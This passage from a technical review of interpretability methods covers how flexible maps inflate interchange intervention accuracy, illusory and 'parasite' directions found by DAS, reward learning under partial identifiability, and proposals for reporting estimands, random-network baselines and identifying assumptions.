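Sutter and colleagues therefore trained several kinds of map, including a non-linear one built from an invertible neural network. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to detect when both pairs matched or neither did. With rotations, IIA for an algorithm that first checks each pair separately fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the network represents these checks in earlier layers. With the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the checks depended on the map. The most flexible map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

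Flexible maps didn't fit every algorithm. One whose variable copied the first vector stayed at about 50% with all the maps. The activations seemed to contain that vector, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map lacked the capacity to use it.

They then turned to the earlier task of choosing between "Ann" and "Ben" after a sentence that repeats one of the names. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two. In Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% at every size *before any training*, when the models could not do the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, and simpler maps came to fit it as training went on:

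| Map | Fit to the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, eight layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including at random initialization |
| Non-linear, four layers | Similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, one or two layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Rotation | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

A random network doesn't satisfy the definition of a causal abstraction, even with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Swapping in values from the same input changes nothing, so a network that normally gives the wrong answer will still give it. Such a network can score 100% only if the test leaves these swaps out. These results show that a high IIA can come entirely from the map, and that a researcher should also check the network's answers without any swaps.

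### An illusion with a single direction

Rotations are too rigid to act as lookup tables, but they can mislead in another way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network with one input x and three hidden activations:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

The first activation varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries x to the output.

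Now swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), so their values along v differ by 4/√2, and the swap adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0):

h′ = (3, 2, 1)

output = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network outputs the source's value, as if it stored x along v. But swapping only h₁ or only h₂ leaves the output at 1. The swap along v changes the output because v combines h₁, which differs between the inputs, with h₂, which affects the output.

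Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the name task. Earlier research had identified attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads that use this signal. Layer 8's *MLP* lies between them. This block expands 768 numbers to 3,072 and compresses them back to 768, so at least 2,304 directions in its middle stage have no effect on its output. The earlier research had found no significant contribution from this block, but Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in it that affected the model's choice.

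For comparison, they also ran DAS on the *residual stream*, the running total of all layers' outputs, which carries everything that later layers receive at that position in the text. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. Above 100%, the preference reversed on average:

| What the swap replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
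| All activations | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and replacing all the activations slightly strengthens the correct preference. In the residual stream, where "disconnected" means having no direct influence on where the three main name-choosing heads attend, all three swaps have similar effects. DAS can therefore find a direction that the model really uses, but its score alone doesn't show whether it has done so.

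Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports their argument that a direction can be faithful to the model's computation even if later layers ignore part of it. For example, an earlier layer might write x along (1, 1) while later layers use only the second coordinate. The direction (1, 1) would then be partly disconnected but still represent x. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions may be artefacts of particular evaluation methods and that they depend on the definition of causality.

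Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the three-activation network are arbitrary. In that network, v·h = x/√2 and the output responds to v with a weight of √2, so v alone carries all of x to the output. If we rotate the coordinates to make v an axis, h₃ becomes the direction that combines a disconnected part with a dormant one.

They argue that GPT-2 is different because a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream's. They also expect every MLP between two communicating components to contain such a direction, and find it implausible that all these MLPs really represent the signal in pairs of directions whose effects cancel. The dispute is partly about whether the boundaries between a network's components are special. Swaps alone can't settle that, so treating the boundaries as special is an identifying assumption.

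### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues define a *parasite feature* as a combination of one direction that separates inputs by some property and another, causally unrelated direction that changes the output. The model may use both directions for different purposes, so a combined direction can be misleading even if neither part is disconnected.

Invertible linear maps create such combinations more easily than rotations do, because the direction r that measures the difference need not be the direction w that receives the push:

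h′ = h_base + [r·(h_source − h_base)]w, with r·w = 1.

Suppose one direction separates sentences about a man, which score between −1.1 and −0.9, from sentences about a woman, which score between 0.9 and 1.1. A perpendicular direction controls the verb. The model continues with "are" if the verb score is above 0.5 and with "is" if it is below −0.5. Every sentence has a singular subject and a verb score of −2.

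Let r be the gender direction, and let w be the gender direction plus twice the verb direction. A swap from a woman's sentence into a man's raises the verb score by at least 2 × 1.8 = 3.6, to 1.6 or more, so the model continues with "are". A swap between two men's sentences changes the score by at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the model still continues with "is". These results make gender seem to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

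The general theorem requires that the two directions aren't parallel and that

gap/spread > (max + δ)/(2d).

In the example, d = 0.9 is how far each group lies from zero along the gender direction, and spread = 0.2 is the largest difference within a group. Along the verb direction, δ = 0.5 is the threshold, max = 2 is the size of the largest score, and gap = 1.5 is the smallest distance between a score and the threshold. The right-hand side, 1.39, is the amplification that guarantees that a swap between groups flips the output. The left-hand side, 7.5, is the amplification at which a swap within a group might also flip it, so any factor between the two works.

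A rotation can't amplify in this way, because it forces r and w to be equal. It can transfer at most half the difference in gender to the verb score. Here that is 1.1, so the score stays at −0.9 or lower. The theorem for rotations therefore has stricter conditions. It requires d to exceed max + δ and limits the spread within each group.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues needed maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Their maps rotate all the activations and then apply an invertible linear transformation to two coordinates. They trained these maps on Pythia-1B, using 400 pairs of sentences with openings like "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". On 50 new pairs, swapping the subject's gender changed the model's preference between singular and plural verbs, although English verb forms don't depend on the subject's gender.

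Plain rotations were less effective in Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B. In GPT-2 Medium, they did as well as the more flexible maps, and at the best layer either kind shifted the odds about twelvefold. The paper does not establish why the models differ, but restricting the search to rotations isn't a reliable safeguard.

Checking the model's ordinary answers would reveal the mismatch in this example. An algorithm in which women take plural verbs predicts "are" for "The woman next to the counter", but the model normally prefers "is". The proof shows that swaps within a group leave the model's output unchanged, so the output after a swap matches the algorithm only if the ordinary output already did.

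### Swapping whole blocks

A more flexible map can't raise the IIA unless it mixes one variable's coordinates with another's. Suppose each variable has its own block of coordinates and a swap always replaces the whole block. If we apply an invertible function within each block, swap a block and then undo the function, we get the same result as swapping the original block, however complicated the function is.

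*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) studies what this implies for methods that recover blocks but leave the coordinates inside them undetermined. For example, one network might represent a place by latitude and longitude, and another by distance and bearing from London. Setting the whole block to "Paris" means the same in both networks, but setting only the first coordinate changes the latitude in one and the distance from London in the other.

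They prove that a change of representation preserves every causal abstraction built on given blocks of coordinates if and only if it applies an invertible function within each block and then reorders the coordinates. The researcher must also keep track of which coordinates now belong to which concept. Mixing coordinates from different blocks can break an abstraction. Suppose two yes-or-no concepts have one coordinate each, x₁ and x₂, and we change the coordinates to y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now requires copying y₂ into y₁ instead of setting y₁ to a fixed value, and recovering x₁ requires both new coordinates.

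Mixing blocks leaves some abstractions intact. If a concept is the XOR of two coordinates in its block, XORing both with the same bit from another block leaves the concept unchanged, because the bit cancels.

In a small test, Zaghw and colleagues trained a reference network and ten others to encode and reconstruct artificial data. Six of the ten reconstructed the data too poorly to use. In the other four, interventions carried over from the reference network gave a normalized error of at most 0.012, compared with 0.007 in the reference network. The networks had the same two-block structure as the process that generated the data, so the test doesn't show how to find blocks in a language model. The theorem also takes the abstraction as given, and would preserve one built on a parasite feature just as well as one built on a genuine feature.

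### Testing the restrictions

*Linearity* is the most common restriction. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's ability, so rotations seem more trustworthy than the flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. The researchers cite evidence that models represent some variables non-linearly, in which case a search limited to rotations could miss a variable the model uses.

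*Limiting the map's complexity* is a more gradual restriction, but no theory determines where to set the limit. The same problem arose in the debate over how powerful a probe should be.

A *random-network baseline* gives a partial answer. The eight-layer map fits the Pythia model equally well before and after training, so its success is not evidence of what the model has learned. The one-layer map's success is more informative because it reaches a perfect score only after considerable training. In a similar check, Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of GPT-2's MLP block with random ones and still found a direction in it with a stronger effect than the original one. But a parasite feature could pass this kind of test, since training may create separating and steering directions that a random network lacks.

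*Held-out interventions* expose memorization. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their non-linear maps on names absent from the maps' training data, IIA was low. But Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction still worked on new names, objects, places and sentence patterns. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also trained a map that made a review's topic (entertainment or food) control whether Llama 3.1 8B called the review positive or negative. On reviews made of new nouns and adjectives, swapping the topic changed the odds 37-fold on average. New inputs don't expose an illusion if its two directions behave the same way on all of them.

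Deliberately wrong algorithms provide a stricter baseline, much as control tasks do for probes. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a plausible algorithm for this has a variable that records whether the units carry a 1. Replacing that variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value in 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations don't reveal such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps of Sutter, Yao and colleagues do. However, maps of the same kind could also make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Those algorithms are wrong because a carry from the units always adds 10, so the success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses a carry variable in this form.

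Deleting the two dimensions that the map used for the carry only lowered the model's arithmetic accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. Other parts of the network might have compensated for the deletion, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that addition doesn't depend on those dimensions. The model may still represent the carry non-linearly.

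## Acting and reporting when several answers remain

People often have to act before the data single out one hypothesis. Take the commuter who rode a bus that was late half the time instead of a bicycle worth 4. Under R1, a punctual ride is worth 10 and a late one 0. Under R2 the values are 0 and 10, and under R3 they are 1 and 9. The bus is worth 5 on average in each case, so all three reward functions fit the commuter's behaviour. Now the bus becomes perfectly punctual, and an assistant has to book either the bus or the bicycle. The table shows the loss from each choice, meaning how far it falls short of the better one:

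| Choice | Loss under R1 | Loss under R2 | Loss under R3 | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2.33 |
| Bicycle | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

An assistant can act without deciding which reward function is true. It can book the bus to guard against the worst case or the bicycle to minimize the average loss.

The average depends on how we count the hypotheses. R3 is almost a copy of R2, so including both gives extra weight to the case for the bicycle. Without R3, the average losses would be 2 for the bus and 3 for the bicycle, and both rules would choose the bus. The worst-case rule is barely affected by near-copies but is sensitive to extreme hypotheses. A fourth reward function, with −10 for a punctual ride and 20 for a late one, also fits the old behaviour. Including it raises the bus's largest loss to 14, so the worst-case rule would then choose the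 bicycle.

Choosing at random can lower the worst-case expected loss. With the original three reward functions, booking the bus 60% of the time gives an expected loss of at most 2.4. Asking the commuter would be better still. If the three functions are equally likely, a truthful answer reduces the average loss by 2 points per trip, which is the average loss of the best choice made without asking.

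### Protecting against the worst compatible reward

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn the worst-case rule into a general method. Let 𝓡 be the set of reward functions compatible with the data, and L(r, x) the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. They choose the x that minimizes

max L(r, x) over all r in 𝓡.

They call the resulting minimum the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task, since no choice can guarantee a smaller loss. For the commuter, it is 2.4 if the assistant is allowed to choose at random. The test by Skalse and colleagues shows only whether an ambiguity is harmless, while this number also measures how large the loss could be even with the best choice.

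The choice x can be a policy, a number or a reward function. When it is a reward function, the best choice may be incompatible with the data. For example, if the data allow a reward of only 0 or 1, guessing 0.5 limits the error to 0.5, while guessing 0 or 1 could give an error of 1.

The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another by a person's standards. Let M and m be the largest and smallest differences in expected total reward between the two policies under any compatible reward function. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which is off by at most (M − m)/2. Finding M and m is a convex optimization problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. The guarantee for finite data also assumes that some reward function satisfies every constraint by a margin of ξ, and the amount of data required grows as 1/ξ².

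Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated person, Alice, who values balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. These objects lie along a three-lane road, and the task is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The learner received one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. The differences compatible with this feedback ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the estimate was the midpoint, 0.20, with an error of at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary compatible reward function would have guaranteed only an error of at most 1.64.

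The range includes zero, so the six pieces of data don't show which policy Alice prefers. Anyone who saw only the estimate of 0.20 would miss this. The bound depends on rewards lying between 0 and 1 and on all the data being correct. If Alice had misjudged one comparison, the compatible set might exclude her true reward, and the error could exceed 0.82.

### Averaging over the compatible set

The same researchers consider worst-case choices potentially too conservative, and in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) they minimize an average loss instead. An expert acts in one environment, and the learner needs a policy for another, perhaps with a limit on costs. If w(r) is the weight on reward function r, the learner minimizes

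∫ w(r) [V*(r) − V^π(r)] dr,

where V^π(r) is the expected total reward of policy π under r, and V*(r) is the highest total any permitted policy can achieve. V*(r) doesn't depend on π, and V^π(r) is linear in r. Minimizing the average loss is therefore the same as planning with the weighted average of the reward functions, their *centroid*. In the commuter's case, the average value of a punctual ride is (10 + 0 + 1)/3 = 3.67, less than the bicycle's 4.

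The difficult part is choosing the weights. Lazzati and Metelli prove that even equal weight for all rewards between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 can stay in A or move permanently to B, where it can choose between two activities. If every reward is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the better activity has an expected reward of 1/3, so the probability that moving is optimal is (1 + γ/3)/2, or 58%, before anyone has observed the agent.

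They therefore limit the values of states and the disadvantages of inferior actions, rather than the rewards. With suitable limits, every policy the expert might follow gets the same total weight, at least in the original environment. For noisy agents, this covers policies that give every action at least a minimum probability.

For a maximum-causal-entropy agent, the centroid is then λ log π(a|s). Cao and colleagues showed that every reward compatible with such an agent is λ log π(a|s) plus terms in the freely chosen state values v. These terms average out because the limits on v are symmetric around zero. For an agent that always takes one optimal action, the centroid can be scaled to give 1 for the observed action and 0 for the others. In states the agent never visits, every action gets 1/k, where k is the number of actions.

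The first formula is the reward with v(B) = 0 from the two-state example. It values A and B equally, so an assistant using it would treat placing the agent in B as neutral, even if the agent would gain or lose 2. In the states the agent visits, the second formula is the reward Armstrong and Mindermann used to make any behaviour look perfectly rational. The centroid is thus a rule for acting without knowing what the agent wants, and choosing it adds no evidence about the agent's goals. Lazzati and Metelli say they do not assume the true reward was drawn from their weights.

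If the model of the agent is right, planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is also optimal for the true reward. This isn't guaranteed in a new environment. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, where the new environment reversed the direction of every movement action, the centroid policy closely resembled one that copied the expert's visits and actions as far as the new grid allowed. Because the simulations compared the policy with imitation rather than with a known reward, they don't show how well the method serves what an expert wants. The method is also limited to problems small enough to list every state and action.

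When a mistake would be irreversible, the largest possible loss deserves the most attention. Average loss is easier to defend as a criterion when a choice is repeated across many people, provided the weights match how common each reward function is among them. An auditor who has a probability distribution over a language model's possible rewards, as Bou and colleagues do, can take the weights from it, but they then depend on the assumptions behind that distribution.

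### Whether interpretability needs a unique explanation

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether they need to narrow the candidate explanations to one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation's fit to a network is well defined. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic view that explanations are models for prediction and control, and that the right one depends on its purpose.

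The two positions are closer than they sound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims. On the pragmatic view, which explanation fits best is an objective question once the purpose is fixed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that someone who believes in one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

There is a sharper disagreement about whether it is enough for a method to work. Nanda and colleagues (2025) propose judging interpretability by its success on proxy tasks chosen to represent an ultimate goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports conclusions about the goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy and fail the goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes that fail on new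 kinds of data. These failures show that success in one setting may not carry over to another, but not that a unique explanation is necessary, since it is enough for all the remaining explanations to agree about the new setting.

Classical mechanics offers a case where two explanations coexist without trouble. Suppose a mass m hangs on a spring of stiffness k, and x is its distance from rest. The Lagrangian description uses the position x and velocity ẋ:

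L = ½mẋ² − ½kx², with d/dt(∂L/∂ẋ) = ∂L/∂x.

The Hamiltonian description uses the position and momentum p:

H = p²/(2m) + ½kx², with ẋ = ∂H/∂p and ṗ = −∂H/∂x.

The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian descriptions of a mass on a spring both give mẍ = −kx, and p = mẋ translates one into the other. If an experimenter stiffens the spring or pushes the mass, the two descriptions change in matching ways and still agree, so no experiment on the spring could favour either. Physicists use whichever is more convenient.

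Some ambiguities in interpretability are between equivalent descriptions. If we apply an invertible change of coordinates at a model's last layer, or relabel a neuron's "true" as "false", we can translate the new description exactly into the old one. Neither version is more correct, just as a Lagrangian description of a spring is no more correct than an equivalent one.

Preferring the smallest circuit can still leave more than one candidate, as an example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows. A network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes A and B, and outputs "A or B". If we set everything outside the circuit to 0, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the network's output. {A} and {B} tie for smallest, and no preference that treats the two nodes alike can choose between them.

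If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} omits A and still predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes {A} in the same way. Only {A, B} matches both results, and the preference for simplicity had excluded it. {B} could be interpreted as leaving A's effect unspecified, but then it can't predict what happens when A changes.

The comparison with mechanics fails here because the two forms of mechanics agree whatever forces are applied, while the circuits agreed only under the conditions tried so far. Using the comparison to defend several explanations of a network therefore requires a translation between them that also covers untried interventions. We know which interventions to try in the small network, but finding them in a large one, where a duplicate path may operate only in some contexts, is an open problem.

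The tolerable amount of ambiguity also depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues propose, as ideas to test, that classifying texts requires knowing activations only up to an invertible linear change of coordinates and a shift, that steering requires knowing which group of coordinates belongs to a concept, and that editing a single piece of knowledge requires knowing the individual coordinates.

### Stating what the evidence determines

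Joshi and colleagues want researchers to report three things with their results. The *estimand* is the exact quantity they are trying to learn. The *intervention class* is the set of changes to the model that the claim concerns. The *equivalence class* is the set of answers that the evidence leaves open. For the "A or B" network, someone who had only deleted nodes outside a circuit would report that {A}, {B} and {A, B} all remain.

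Evidence about how a model refuses harmful requests can support one claim but not a stronger one. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, this supports "refusal is decodable from this layer", but not "this layer computes refusal". If changing those activations makes the model refuse, the layer affects refusals under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change would work against a new way of tricking the model.

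A third kind of claim is about a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that tricked it. Joshi and colleagues argue that such claims require a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. This seems easier to do for a network than for a patient, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and change one activation. But a claim about a concept, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognized the danger", also depends on whether the changed activation represents that concept.

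In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The strength rating depended largely on a claim's verbs, with "encodes", for instance, treated as potentially causal. The paper acknowledges that such wording may only reflect the field's conventions, so the study measures how readers could interpret the claims more than what researchers believed.

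### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance. Interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

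The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as an estimate, with a declared target and a measure of error. Researchers specify a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how far two answers differ. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)], with q drawn from μ.

The explanation is identifiable if only one admissible explanation minimizes L, apart from differences declared harmless in advance. Interchange intervention accuracy equals 1 − L when the questions are interchanges chosen uniformly and D is 0 for a matching output and 1 otherwise.

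For the "A or B" network, adding questions about setting A or B to 1 cuts the number of circuits with zero error from three to one. Adding questions can never enlarge the set of perfect explanations, so removing questions cannot make an explanation unique. Restricting which explanations are allowed can make one unique, but the restriction is an assumption that readers need to know about.

Researchers should also compare their result with *computational nulls*, altered networks that lack the mechanism in question. If they apply the same method to B randomized networks, the p-value is

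p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well)/(B + 1).

Twenty randomized networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 = 0.048.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, using 100 randomized networks each time. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomized versions. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomized networks only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, probes for geographic location clearly beat those on the randomized networks in the final layers, though much of the information was already in the vectors that represent individual words.

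BERT's activations may still contain information about sentiment despite these results. Even a randomized network gives different words different activations, so a probe may learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews. The test measures what training added to that information.

Comparing a trained network with random networks also can't show which explanation of it is correct. {A} and {B} each reproduce the output perfectly, so both could easily pass this test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore also asks researchers to report all the explanations that fit, the error of the best one, and the uncertainty from limited data. If even the best explanation has a large error, the true one may not be among those considered.

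### Disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a rule modelled on econometrics. An abstract should say whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, how the evidence is supposed to identify the cause. The main text should list the identifying assumptions in a numbered section, test them or say what would count against them, and explain how the conclusions change if they fail. A researcher who reported {B} as the mechanism of the "A or B" network would have to state the assumption that no other path can produce the output, which setting A to 1 would refute.

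To see whether papers already do this, Lin and Liu examined ten well-known ones on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing:

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the main text state its identifying assumptions in a dedicated section? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does the paper include a test that could refute them? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it treat a performance score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

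The two papers that avoided the last problem both critiqued existing methods. One was the study of illusory directions by Makelov and colleagues. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the counts don't estimate how common these practices are.

A second audit, in which two coders reviewed 30 papers, again found no dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders had only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Abstracts rarely mention such a section, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed. The evidence that these sections are missing therefore comes mainly from the ten papers in the first audit.

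Using a strict rule to resolve disagreements between coders, Lin and Liu found that 19 of 30 papers substituted a performance score for assumptions. Using a permissive rule, they found 26. The coders agreed on 77% of papers for this question and on 57% for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 for the first question and 0.26 for the second. When another coder went through the same records, kappa against the strict results was only 0.25 and 0.08, respectively.

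Lin and Liu attribute some of the disagreement to papers that state their limitations too informally to classify, but vague coding rules or the missing full texts could also explain it. Their argument doesn't rely on the counts, because a causal conclusion depends on its assumptions regardless of how many papers state them. They recognize that a compulsory section could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that it states real assumptions and what would refute them.
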